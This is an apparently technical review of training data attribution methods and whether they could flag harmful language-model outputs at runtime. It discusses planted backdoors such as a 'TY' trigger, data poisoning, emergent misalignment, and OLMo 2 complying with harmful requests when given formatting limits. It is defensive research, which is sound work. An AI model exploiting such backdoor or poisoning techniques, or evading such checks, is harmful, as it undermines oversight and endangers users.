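Researchers often grade attribution methods by the linear datamodeling score. They remove a random subset of the training data, often 1%, retrain the model and measure how much the loss on a query changes. The attribution method predicts this change from the sum of the removed examples' influence scores. After repeating this for many subsets, the researchers calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes. A score of 1 means the method ranked the subsets perfectly, and 0 means its ranking was no better than chance. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic et al., 2026) used 300 retrained models for each removal size, but five subsets are enough to show the calculation.

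| Removed subset | Predicted change in loss | Actual change in loss | Predicted rank | Actual rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

For n subsets, the correlation is 1 − 6S/(n(n² − 1)), where S is the sum of the squared differences. Here the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8.

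The predictions in this example are 5 to 20 times too small, but the score is high because it depends only on their order. Ilyas and Engstrom found that predictions from EK-FAC and from TRAK, another method based on compressed gradients, were of the wrong order of magnitude. This matters for a runtime check with a fixed alarm threshold, which needs influence scores that are comparable across outputs. The removed subsets are also random, so each contains a little of every kind of training data, whereas a check must estimate the effect of one whole cluster.

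Methods that are practical to run don't do very well even on this lenient measure. Ilyas and Engstrom report that existing methods score about 0.25 for image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and do no better than random guessing for a fine-tuned language model with 2 billion parameters. Better curvature estimates help. In tests on CIFAR-10 with five repetitions, Kreer and colleagues found that EK-FAC and their own method performed about equally well, and both beat gradient similarity and TRAK. On a small fine-tuned language model, EK-FAC did better than their method.

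### Tests with known sources

Another way to test an attribution method is to check whether it ranks the right training examples highest. Sindlinger and colleagues built cases in which the right examples were known, at least approximately. They chose a property, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact, then trained one model on the full text and another on the same text without the sentences that contained the property. If only the model trained on the full text got a test item right, the removed sentences were presumably the reason, and an attribution method should rank them near the top.

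The researchers trained GPT-2-style models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. Most of the text came from Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed writing, but one model for the factual tests was trained on Wikipedia. The researchers compared gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC on samples of about five million sentences, with BM25 keyword search as a baseline. The main measure was precision in the top ten, the share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that contained the property. The table gives results for the models with the largest training sets.

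| Property | Correct and incorrect example | Precision of the best influence method | Keyword search by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars / There are all cars | Up to 86% | Worse |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | Up to 51% | About equal |
| Words that need a negative | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | Up to 51% | Worse |
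| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 30% | Better, at 100% |
| Facts, Common Corpus | Paris is in France / Paris is in Germany | At most 35% | Worse |
| Facts, Wikipedia | As above | At most 26% | Worse |

K-FAC did best on grammar, TrackStar did best on facts, and gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. For most combinations of phenomenon, method and amount of training text, sentences with the property scored higher on average than other sentences. The scores are therefore informative, but most of the top-ranked sentences can still lack the property.

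These results also rely on having both a correct and an incorrect example, whereas an operator would have only the model's answer. The researchers ranked sentences by the difference between their influence on the correct example and on the incorrect one, which cancels out much of what the two examples have in common. Ranking by influence on the correct example alone worked about as well for facts, quantifiers and questions, but not for reflexive pronouns or words that need a negative. Keyword search improved substantially on facts without the contrast. The two factual statements differ in only one name, so with the contrast it was effectively searching for that name alone.

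The low precision on facts has more than one possible explanation. The researchers tested only facts whose two names appeared together at least ten times in the training text. They removed every sentence containing both names, and sentences containing just one if that name was not very common. Accuracy fell by only 3.7 percentage points from 18.8% on the 601 facts in Common Corpus, and by 3.2 points from 20.5% on the 3,221 in Wikipedia. Much of the models' factual performance evidently came from other text, so a method that returned other text was not necessarily wrong.

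Sindlinger and colleagues measured precision only on facts that the full model knew and the filtered model did not, 52 from Common Corpus and 261 from Wikipedia. The 3.7-point drop on Common Corpus is a net loss of about 22 facts, so if the filtered model lost 52, it must have gained about 30 others. The researchers attribute such gains to the removal of competing answers. With fewer mentions of Warsaw in the training text, for example, a model can become more likely to name Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. But they trained only one pair of models for each comparison and shuffled the data differently for the two, so some of the losses and gains may be due to chance.

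Most of the sentences K-FAC returned for facts in the Wikipedia model were related to the question. About 66% of the top-ten results contained only one of the fact's two names, and 19% contained both. About 22% were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers say these fragments ranked highly because gradients were scaled to equal length, which gives a name more weight in a very short text. A safety check could make the same mistake and rank passing mentions of a toxin above the passage that explains how to make it.

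### From single documents to clusters

No one has repeated this kind of controlled test on the pretraining data of a large model. Grosse and colleagues judged the rankings for their 52-billion-parameter model largely by reading the top-ranked passages, and Chang and colleagues checked theirs with one further training step instead of retraining. Ruis and colleagues (2025) used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. According to Sindlinger and colleagues' summary of that study, documents supporting a fact appeared among the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases.

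A runtime check could score clusters of documents instead of finding individual ones, if the cluster scores are reliable. The best retraining evidence on groups comes from *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, a study of 15 grammatical phenomena in five 67-million-parameter models. The Yale researchers used EK-FAC to score about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each phenomenon, they excluded the sentences that displayed it directly, then removed the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences from the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus. They retrained with the same starting parameters and data order.

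Removing the sentences selected for a phenomenon lowered accuracy on it more than removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency did. This held for all 15 phenomena in all five models, with an average extra loss of 3 to 44 percentage points and a median of about 12. Removing the selected sentences lowered accuracy on the other phenomena by a median of only 0.3 points.

Influence scores can pick out groups of text that matter to a particular ability, including text that does not show the ability directly. But each ranking drew on at least 307 pairs of test sentences, whereas a runtime check has only one output to work with. The scores also defined the groups, while an operator would need clusters with labels such as "toxin synthesis" before any output arrived.

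Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, used clusters defined in advance. They divided OLMo3-7B's web and document training text into 576 bins, one for each combination of 24 topics and 24 formats, such as question-and-answer forums or documentation. Citing earlier work, they considered scores for single documents too noisy to interpret, so they sampled up to 10,000 documents per bin, scored them with TrackStar and averaged the results.

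Averaging reduces random error. If the errors in 10,000 scores are independent, the error in their average is 100 times smaller than the error in a single score. Averaging does not reduce errors that a whole bin shares, such as those from a poor curvature estimate or from scaling short texts.

The pattern of scores across bins differed between abilities. The pattern for SocialIQA, a test of reasoning about everyday social situations, correlated at no more than 0.22 with the patterns for three other tests, which covered science reasoning, science knowledge and social-science knowledge. Some results are hard to interpret. For example, the strongest bin by far for social reasoning was literature in the format of customer support, which counted strongly against both knowledge tests.

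Matlin and colleagues checked the scores with unlearning, comparing what happened within each topic when a model forgot the documents that scored highest for a test and when it forgot random ones. The high-scoring documents mattered clearly more than random ones for SocialIQA and weakly more for science knowledge. There was no significant difference for social-science knowledge, and on science reasoning, forgetting the high-scoring documents did slightly less damage than forgetting random ones.

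This comparison mainly tests the ranking of documents within a topic. It does not directly show that the highest-scoring bins matter more than the others, which a cluster-based check would rely on. The profiles also average over every question in a test, whereas a check on a single output could pool only documents. The whole project took about 37,000 GPU-hours.

### Violated assumptions and random seeds

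*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2021) and *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae and colleagues, 2022) both found that influence estimates for deep networks often disagree with actual leave-one-out retraining. Besides the violated assumption about the shape of the loss, Zhu and Cangelosi point to differences in the starting parameters and in the path that training takes.

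Bae and colleagues also showed that the usual fixes, such as damping, shift what the formula estimates away from the effect of leave-one-out retraining and towards the finished model's response to reweighting an example. That response isn't counterfactual influence, though it might still be useful for monitoring.

Retraining is itself a noisy standard for judging influence estimates. A number called the seed determines the random parameters that training starts from and the random order of the data. Suppose removing a cluster raises the loss on an answer by 0.02 on average, but the loss varies by 0.1 from one seed to another. Comparing one model trained with the cluster and one trained without it would then reveal almost nothing about the cluster's effect.

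Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected squared error of a prediction into the squared gap between the prediction and the average result over all seeds, which a better method can reduce, and the variance between seeds, which no method can reduce. Mlodozeniec and colleagues, in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), respond by changing what attribution should predict. Kreer and colleagues describe the new target as how removing data changes the whole distribution of models that training could produce.

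An operator only needs to know what the training run behind the model in use would have produced without the data. With the seed fixed, that question has a definite answer, so seed sensitivity doesn't rule out an accurate runtime check. It does make such a check difficult to validate, because few tests can reproduce a large training run exactly, and a method that is right on average may be wrong about the model in use.

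### Disagreement between methods

If several methods gave similar scores, one might trust them without retraining the model to check them. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods from four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and word overlap. They fine-tuned seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on each of five tasks, including mathematics, coding and reading comprehension, and used 1,000 documents to compare the methods for each pairing of model and task.

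Methods from different families ranked the documents very differently, and the correlation between gradient and embedding methods was negligible. The pattern was similar in all seven models, so random noise is unlikely to explain it. Some disagreement is expected, because resemblance is different from influence. Word-overlap methods often matched documents that shared only a prompt template. Gradient, internal-state and embedding methods sometimes grouped safety refusals with answers about the model's knowledge cutoff date, which is an unrelated topic.

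The disagreement within the gradient family is more worrying for a runtime check. The rankings from plain gradient similarity and from an influence function with a Hessian estimate were almost uncorrelated. Schoenegger and Roth found that the scores from one method could still usually predict which of two documents the other would rank higher, and they conclude that the two retain much of the same information. But they fitted this prediction separately for each test item, and the fit could reverse the order. Two methods could therefore pass this test while disagreeing about which documents support an answer and which oppose it, a distinction that a safety check needs. The study did not retrain models on reduced data, so it cannot show which method is right.

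The evidence on TrackStar also conflicts. It beat keyword search when Chang and colleagues trained a model for one further step on the top passages from each method. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, using sentences written by a small model trained on Wikipedia text. A training step on TrackStar's top ten passages changed the probability of the sentence by 8.9%, compared with 8.8% for random passages and 57% for the top ten from keyword search.

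This result deserves caution because it rests on 25 sentences and comes from researchers who were promoting a competing method. That method trains the model slightly towards and slightly away from an output, then looks for training examples whose loss differs between the two versions. The researchers also left out the query-specific part of TrackStar's curvature estimate, and their measure counted changes in either direction. Still, if a method can beat keyword search in one setting and barely beat random choice in another, an operator could not assume that it would work on dangerous outputs without testing it on them.

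### Near-exact estimates and their limits

MAGIC provides the strongest evidence against these doubts. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed 1% of the data, they found linear datamodeling scores of 0.96 for the CIFAR-10 classifier and 0.97 for the 2-billion-parameter language model, and the predicted losses were also the right size. Chen and colleagues measured scores of 0.995 for a 92-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on 2,048 passages and 0.91 for a CIFAR-10 classifier. So influence functions can predict the results of retraining deep networks when the calculation is exact, the training is smooth and the seed is fixed. Much of the inaccuracy of methods that use less compute must come from their approximations.

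The language-model results cover only fine-tuning data. Both teams started from a pretrained model, and for the 2-billion-parameter model Ilyas and Engstrom adjusted only a small set of added parameters. The calculations therefore left out pretraining data, which supplies most of a model's information about weapons or toxins. The method is also far too slow for a runtime check, because each query takes three to five times as much computation as the training run. That was 15 minutes on one GPU for CIFAR-10. For a model whose pretraining took a month, tracing one answer would take three to five months on the same hardware.

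Exactness also doesn't solve redundancy. MAGIC calculates the effect of a very small change in each example's weight and extrapolates linearly to full removal, so two interchangeable documents would still both score close to zero. The linear datamodeling score would rarely expose this error, because a random 1% of the data contains both documents only about once in 10,000 draws. Larger removals also made predictions worse in the CIFAR-10 tests by Chen and colleagues, where MAGIC's score fell from 0.91 to 0.78 when they removed 5% of the data instead of 1%, although it did not fall for their language model.

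Chen and colleagues have tried to reduce the compute needed for near-exact attribution by combining queries. One backward pass through training can measure any weighted sum of the queries' influences, and their method estimates the individual scores from a limited number of these sums. With 50 passes for 500 queries, it reached a linear datamodeling score of 0.39 on the language model and 0.34 on CIFAR-10. With 100 passes, the scores rose to 0.55 and 0.45. This beat every practical alternative they tried with the same compute, but it was less than half of MAGIC's score on CIFAR-10 and only slightly more than half on the language model, and it still required 100 passes through training. The method also needs the whole batch of queries at the start, whereas a runtime check receives outputs one at a time.

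## Tracing known harmful behaviour back to its data

The third premise is that influence scores separate harmful outputs from harmless ones. For that to hold, harmful outputs must depend on harmful training data, and harmless outputs must depend on the same data much less. Most experiments test only the link from harmful outputs to harmful data. Researchers start with outputs they already know are harmful, rank the training examples by their influence on those outputs, and count how many harmful examples come near the top. A runtime check would have to use the ranking to decide whether an unjudged output is harmful. These experiments can therefore show that harmful outputs trace back to harmful data, which a check would need, but not how often harmless outputs would trace back to the same examples.

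### Recovering planted examples

The simplest test is to mix a few harmful examples into a clean fine-tuning set and see whether a method finds them. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), Li, Zhao and colleagues added 250 harmful examples to 4,750 clean ones and fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Llama 2 gave harmful responses to 0.53% of harmful test requests after fine-tuning on clean data alone and to 100% after fine-tuning on the mixture, so the planted examples caused the behaviour.

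Representation gradient tracing uses the model's activations instead of its parameters. For each example, it takes the activations at the last token of the prompt, which summarise the request. It combines these with the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at the first token of the response, which describes how the activations would have to change for the model to begin that response. The score for two examples is the cosine similarity between their resulting vectors, which compares the vectors' directions and ignores their magnitudes.

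When Li and colleagues' method ranked training examples for a single harmful output, 97% to 99% of the top 250 were planted, depending on the model. A random ranking would give 5%. LESS, a method that compares compressed gradients by cosine similarity, reached 24% to 29%, and a standard influence function 10% to 23%. Li and colleagues also planted a backdoor triggered by the prefix "TY". Their method again found nearly all the poisoned examples, while the gradient methods did little or no better than chance. They attribute the gradient methods' poor results to response length, since short responses tend to have larger gradients.

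These results are impressive, but the score may reflect resemblance more than influence. The score uses one token from the prompt and one from the response. In this dataset, only the planted examples contained harmful requests or the trigger, so a method that only recognised similar requests would also have done well.

*DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution methods, includes a harder test in which Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) hid between 66 and 97 unsafe conversations among 10,000 ordinary ones. They averaged each training example's attribution scores over 10 or 30 other unsafe conversations. In a second version, they added about a hundred conversations in which the assistant refuses a harmful request. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every unsafe example ranks above every other example and below 0.01 here for a random ranking. The table shows averages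 over three unsafe datasets. WildGuard is an open safety classifier, and activation similarity compares examples by the model's internal states without using gradients.

| Method | Ordinary conversations only | With refusals added |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Activation similarity, 8-billion-parameter Llama | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| LESS, 8-billion-parameter Llama | 0.63 | 0.37 |
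| LESS, 1-billion-parameter Pythia | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| EK-FAC, 1-billion-parameter Pythia | 0.57 | 0.31 |

The refusals hardly affected the classifiers, but the attribution methods often wrongly identified them as sources of unsafe behaviour. This error would matter in practice because developers deliberately include many refusals in their training data.

### Using the model's own output as the query

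The queries in that benchmark came from existing datasets. When Jiao and colleagues instead used the 1-billion-parameter model's own most unsafe responses as queries, the score for LESS fell from 0.39 to 0.10 on one dataset, from 0.72 to 0.006 on another and from 1.00 to 0.002 on the third. The last two scores are no better than chance. This is a serious problem for a runtime check, because the only query it has is the model's own output.

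*Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* (Pan, Shi and colleagues, 2025) explains why this happens. A long harmful answer consists mostly of ordinary words, and its gradient is the sum of the gradients for all its tokens. Suppose 10 tokens in a 200-token answer carry the dangerous content, and each has a gradient of size 4, compared with 1 for an ordinary token. If the sizes simply added up, the dangerous tokens would supply 40 out of 230, or 17% of the total. The ranking would then depend mostly on the rest of the answer.

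For long answers, they used confirmed unsafe training examples as queries instead of the model's outputs. To find these examples, they screened the training set with Llama Guard 3 and had people check the candidates, which always numbered fewer than 200. With 97 unsafe conversations hidden among about 41,700 others, this method scored 0.52 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, against 0.45 for WildGuard. On a second dataset, WildGuard scored higher, at 0.86 to 0.74. A runtime check could not use this method, because the operator needs to trace the sources of a particular output, and the method doesn't use that output as a query.

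Short outputs were easier to trace. Pan and colleagues added 150 gender-biased examples to 10,000 biographies labelled with an occupation, and used 50 of the model's own biased answers as queries. Each answer was just an occupation, so it contained little irrelevant text. Biased examples made up 61 of the 100 top-ranked training examples for one model and 67 for the other.

The later version of this work, *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2026), keeps the unsafe texts as targets but reduces the contribution of neutral tokens in the targets and the training examples. It reports significant improvements in finding jailbreak data and gender bias, and better results than leading methods that mostly rely on classifiers. Denoising could in principle also help with a live output, but the published method still starts from a small set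 of texts known to be unsafe.

Even averaging over many toxic queries was not enough to trace a model's toxicity to a small share of its pretraining text. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) trained a 160-million-parameter model from scratch on a billion tokens of web text. The model's own completions were too rarely toxic and too similar to each other to make good queries, so the researchers averaged gradients over toxic passages from an existing benchmark. They then used EK-FAC to rank the training documents, removed the most influential ones and retrained the model. Removing up to 10% of the documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% and made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

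Coalson and colleagues therefore changed the scores in two ways. They subtracted the average gradient of harmless passages from that of toxic ones, which largely cancels the effect of punctuation and common words. They also scored each training token separately, so that one toxic sentence would neither get a whole document flagged nor be missed because the document's average score was low. They selected up to 2% of the tokens and trained new models with a penalty for predicting them.

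In a billion-parameter model, an attribution-based penalty cut the share of prompts that drew at least one toxic completion in 25 attempts from 59.1% to 6.5%. Removing documents that a toxicity classifier flagged cut it only to 35.7%. But a penalty is a stronger intervention than removal, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from better attribution.

Other evidence also suggests that the harmful signal can be concentrated in a few tokens. In *TAME*, Masud and Parvez (2026) studied emergent misalignment and scored each token in the training responses by how much fine-tuning had raised its probability. They then repeated the fine-tuning, ignoring the loss on the highest-scoring tokens. Misalignment fell 23-fold in a Llama model and 36-fold in a Qwen model, while ignoring the same number of random tokens made no difference. In the Llama model, the important tokens related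 more to how confidently the flawed content was expressed than to its subject, so labelling the data by topic would not have identified them.

### A harmful behaviour that nobody planted

Planted data may be easier to find than data that cause harm by accident. Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri at Goodfire studied a harmful behaviour that arose in the ordinary training of OLMo 2 7B, during direct preference optimisation. This stage trains the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, making the accepted answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

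Before this stage, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. Afterwards it still refused the plain request but complied in 95 of 100 attempts when the prompt set a 50-word limit. Adding a formatting instruction to other harmful requests had a similar effect, and the effect was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter version of the model.

The researchers had the model from just before preference training, so they could isolate what that training had changed. From 8,000 generated requests, they kept the 150 that the earlier model refused and that the later model answered harmfully only when the prompt included a formatting instruction. They ran both models' answers through the earlier model and averaged the activations over each answer. For each prompt, they subtracted the refusal's average from the harmful answer's average. The mean of the 150 differences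 was a direction in activation space that represented the new behaviour.

They then calculated the same kind of difference for each of the 378,000 training pairs, subtracting the rejected answer from the accepted one, and ranked the pairs by cosine similarity to the behaviour. In each of the top five pairs, the accepted answer complied with an explicit or abusive request and the rejected answer refused.

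This method measures how similar activations are, so the evidence that the pairs caused the behaviour comes from retraining. Retraining without the top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, reduced harmful responses to 120 real user prompts by 63%. Removing the same number of pairs chosen by LESS, or by a language model that judged toxicity, reduced them less, although both did better than the activation method when the fewest pairs were removed. Swapping the accepted and rejected labels on the top pairs reduced harmful responses by 78%, with a small loss in mathematics performance. The preference labels were therefore an important part of the cause.

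Xiao and Aranguri also tested larger clusters. Twenty language models had written the answers, and removing every pair with an answer from the four most suspicious models reduced harmful responses by 84%. This isn't directly comparable with the 63%, because this filter would remove about 37% of the pairs if all 20 models had contributed equally. The ranking methods chose different groups of four. The most effective group came from scoring each training pair by its closest match among the 150 differences instead of its similarity to their mean, which suggests that averaging can hide some of the sources.

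Another experiment at Goodfire was closer to runtime use. The researchers took random user prompts, calculated the difference between the two models' answers to each, and looked for clusters of prompts and training pairs with similar differences. Some clusters contained harmful requests that the model had begun to answer. In one of these clusters, the training pairs rewarded compliance, but in another they rewarded refusal, the opposite of what the model had learned.

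Nobody had selected these prompts for being harmful, but someone still had to read the clusters to find the concerning ones. Xiao and Aranguri do not claim that this technique alone would have found the problem with formatting instructions. The technique also requires an earlier model that lacks the behaviour, which an operator may have for preference training but not for knowledge acquired throughout pretraining.

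### Concepts instead of exact words

A query's exact words can lead attribution towards text that shares its vocabulary. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, avoid this by asking which training examples make the model's activations express a concept, such as "evil", more strongly. They represent the concept as a direction v in the activations of one layer. The dot product of v with the activations on a text x measures how strongly the concept is present, and this amount, f_v(x), takes the place of the query's loss in the influence formula:

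I_v(z, x) = −∇f_v(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ g_z

Here ∇f_v(x) lists how quickly the concept's strength changes as each parameter changes. Kowal and colleagues omit the minus sign. The formula above includes it so that a positive score still means support, because a training example supports a concept by raising its strength but supports an output by lowering the loss.

The researchers also derived approximations that need less compute. If one ignores the curvature and the differences in how parameters affect activations across texts, the score depends only on v and the training example. One approximation, projection difference, measures how much more strongly a training answer expresses the concept than the model's own answer to the same prompt does. Another, vector filter, omits this comparison and measures only how strongly the training answer expresses the concept.

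Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8), the activations for the training answer are (3, 4) and those for the model's own answer are (2, 1). The activations differ by (1, 3), so projection difference gives 3.0, while vector filter gives 5.0. If the activations for the model's own answer were already (3, 4), projection difference would be zero because the model would have little to learn from the example, but vector filter would still give 5.0.

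Kowal and colleagues tested these methods on emergent misalignment in a Qwen and a Llama model. They used four datasets, covering extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong answers to mathematics problems. Half the examples in each dataset were misaligned. For the gradient methods, a language model ranked the fine-tuned model's answers by how evil they were, and the researchers averaged the gradients for the top five. Using only the top-ranked answer made little difference, so one output can be enough when another model has already identified it as an extreme case.

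In the main tests on Qwen, removing the examples with the highest concept influence and retraining reduced misalignment more than removing those chosen by standard influence functions. Training only on the highest-ranked examples increased misalignment. With insecure code, it raised the "evil" score to about 10 out of 100, compared with about 1 for the full dataset. The approximations that needed less computation were competitive when the training topic was close to the test questions. Vector filter sometimes failed completely on the mathematics mistakes, which do not look evil.

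They also grouped the training examples into clusters using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features, each ideally corresponding to a recognisable topic or pattern. In one case, the fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge by recommending a weapon, and also mentioned identity checks and free-speech laws. Standard influence functions ranked clusters about legal terms, tax relief and cooking highest. Concept influence gave high ranks to clusters about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, whose examples came almost entirely from the misaligned half of the data.

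Removing whole clusters and retraining confirmed that concept influence was better at finding the clusters that mattered. But the clusters were broad, and the top 20% covered about 70% of the training examples. Their labels would also be a poor basis for an alarm. Text about slavery was a bad sign in this dataset because the researchers had filled the dataset with extreme opinions, but in a normal training set much of the text about slavery would be history.

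A runtime check that uses the concept direction would also first need a direction that represents harm. The strength of that direction in an answer is already the score of an activation probe, so the operator could flag harmful answers without using the training data. Attribution would then explain why an answer was flagged, which is useful for an investigation but is not an independent check.

### Influential data and harmful data

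Attribution can still add information that a classifier lacks, because the examples that look most harmful don't always change the model most. In *DATE-LM*, WildGuard was better than LESS at finding unsafe examples. But when Jiao and colleagues removed each method's 30 top-ranked examples and retrained, the models trained without LESS's choices gave fewer seriously unsafe responses than those trained without WildGuard's, in all nine combinations of model and dataset. They ran this test only on the version without added refusals.

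Pan and colleagues found a similar advantage. Removing 100 examples chosen by attribution cut one model's rate of unsafe responses from 50% to 5%, compared with 15% when the examples were chosen using WildGuard. That test had only 20 prompts, so the two methods differed by two responses.

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, repeating each test with 12 training runs. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, all of which WildGuard labelled unsafe. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed this rate. Removing the most influential 20% lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%.

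Influence scores can therefore rank examples that are all harmful, although the modest drop also shows that the remaining bad advice can easily have the same effect. Paulo and colleagues found that the ranking also depended on the model. Scores from one model helped filter data for another, but less well than the second model's own scores.

Harmful outputs can even be traced to training data on an unrelated subject. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) examined models that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. They compared the gradients of the models' harmful answers to non-coding questions with those of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples. In a Mistral model, a randomly chosen insecure example had a higher average similarity to the harmful answers than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected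 by chance. In a Qwen model, the figure was only 60.4%.

The same method worked on a real fine-tuning set of 939,343 examples. Removing the 20% whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe responses reduced the success of an automated jailbreak attack by up to 22%, more than filtering with a language-model judge did. The removed examples included failed tool calls, arithmetic word problems and ordinary coding tasks. The method is useful for cleaning data, but an operator could hardly take a live answer's dependence on arithmetic word problems as a sign of danger.

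### From fine-tuning to pretraining

Attribution works best in these studies when the training set is small, the harmful data form a distinct group and the query averages the gradients of many outputs that show the same behaviour. Averaging helps because the outputs differ in subject and wording, so the parts of their gradients unrelated to the behaviour largely cancel out. At runtime, the operator has only one output and doesn't yet know which behaviour it represents.

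Li and colleagues' near-perfect results show that averaging isn't always necessary. But their harmful examples made up 5% of a small dataset, and false positives are as much of a problem when harmful documents are rare as when harmful outputs are rare. If a method flagged 99% of harmful examples and 0.1% of harmless ones, about 98% of the examples it flagged in that dataset would be harmful. In a pretraining set with one harmful document in 100,000, only about 1% of the flagged documents would be harmful.

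Fine-tuning experiments also have a clear starting point, since the model usually lacks the behaviour before it sees the data. Knowledge from pretraining builds up over the whole run, and no earlier model differs only in lacking that knowledge. Of the experiments here, only the one by Coalson and colleagues traced harmful behaviour to pretraining text, and the standard method largely failed there. Their corpus was 4,600 times smaller than the one used for OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, and they were looking for toxic language, which is easier to recognise in a text than a dangerous procedure spread across several textbooks.

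When a model explains how to make a toxin, its willingness to answer and its knowledge of the procedure may come from different data. The preference pairs that Xiao and Aranguri found can explain why OLMo 2 stopped refusing certain requests, but not where it learned the content of its answers. Willingness is a general behaviour, so researchers can trace it to fine-tuning by averaging over many outputs. The knowledge needed differs from answer to answer, and none of these studies traced an individual dangerous answer to the pretraining documents the model learned it from.

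## From influence scores to an alarm on a new output

Unlike the tracing experiments, a runtime check has to decide from a new output's influence scores whether the output is harmful. An operator could use either of two plausible rules. The first raises an alarm when influence on the output is unusually concentrated in a few training examples, whatever those examples contain. It needs no labels, but it detects unusual causes, which may not be harmful. The second raises an alarm when a training cluster that the operator labelled as harmful in advance has high influence. It targets harm directly, but it works only if harmless outputs depend much less on the labelled clusters.

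### Unusually concentrated influence

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) give the most complete version of the concentration rule in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*. They studied attacks in which someone plants a few training examples to make a classifier mislabel particular inputs, called targets. For instance, a retailer might poison a spam filter so that it blocks a competitor's emails. If a few planted examples are enough to change a prediction, they must have a lot of influence on it, whereas ordinary predictions tend to depend weakly on many examples. A target should therefore have more training examples with very high influence on it than an ordinary input does.

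Standard influence scores often fail to show this. Hammoudeh and Lowd trained networks to tell frogs from airplanes using 10,000 photos, and added 150 handwritten zeros labelled as airplanes. Networks trained without the zeros classified new zeros almost at random, while networks trained with them always classified new zeros as airplanes, so the planted zeros determined the answer. But none of four standard influence methods consistently ranked zeros among the five most influential examples, and influence functions ranked frogs highest.

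The reason is that well-learned examples have small gradients. In a two-class classifier, an example's gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. That factor is 0.4 when p is 0.6 but 0.001 when p is 0.999. The networks learned the zeros quickly and confidently because training on each zero helped them classify the others, so the zeros' gradients almost vanished. This is the redundancy problem again, and it affects the kind of group of similar examples an attacker would plant.

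Hammoudeh and Lowd correct for it by dividing every gradient by its length, so that only its direction counts. They do this at several points saved during training and add up the results:

GAS(z, q) = Σ_t η_t cos(g_z,t , g_q,t)

GAS stands for gradient aggregated similarity. The sum runs over the saved points t, η_t is the learning rate at each point, and cos is the cosine similarity between the gradients of training example z and query q. The published formula also divides by the batch size, which is the same for every example. Including points from early in training helps because the model had not yet learned the planted examples. With this score, the zeros consistently filled the top five places. However, the score now measures how consistently an example and a query pull the parameters in the same direction, and no longer estimates counterfactual influence.

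The next step is to turn thousands of scores into one number for each input. If v_i is the GAS score of training example i, its anomaly score is

σ_i = (v_i − median) / Q

where Q measures the spread of the scores using the gaps between pairs of them. The usual mean and standard deviation would be a poor choice, because the planted examples would shift both and partly hide themselves. The median and Q stay reliable even if almost half the scores are outliers. The input's final score is its κ-th largest anomaly score, where κ is a number the operator chooses. Suppose κ is 10. An input with 50 planted examples that all score above 8 gets a final score above 8. An ordinary input with one freak example at 8 and every other example below 4 gets a final score below 4. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe an input with many extreme scores as having a heavy upper tail, and they rank inputs by how heavy it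 is.

They tested the method on four published attacks. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for ranking targets above all other inputs. The ranges cover the versions of each attack. The last column is for a variant that rescales the gradient separately in each layer.

| Attack | Effect | Planted share of training data | GAS | GAS by layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor | A burst of noise makes the model hear a spoken digit as the next one | About 1% | 0.92–1.00 | 0.80–1.00 |
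| Image backdoor | Altered pixels or added noise change an image's class | 1.5% | 0.78–1.00 | 0.97–1.00 |
| Text poisoning | Altered film reviews reverse the model's verdict on one review | 0.07% | 0.87–1.00 | 0.91–1.00 |
| Image poisoning | Subtly altered images with unchanged labels change the class of one photo | 0.2% | 0.72–0.90 | 0.33–0.62 |

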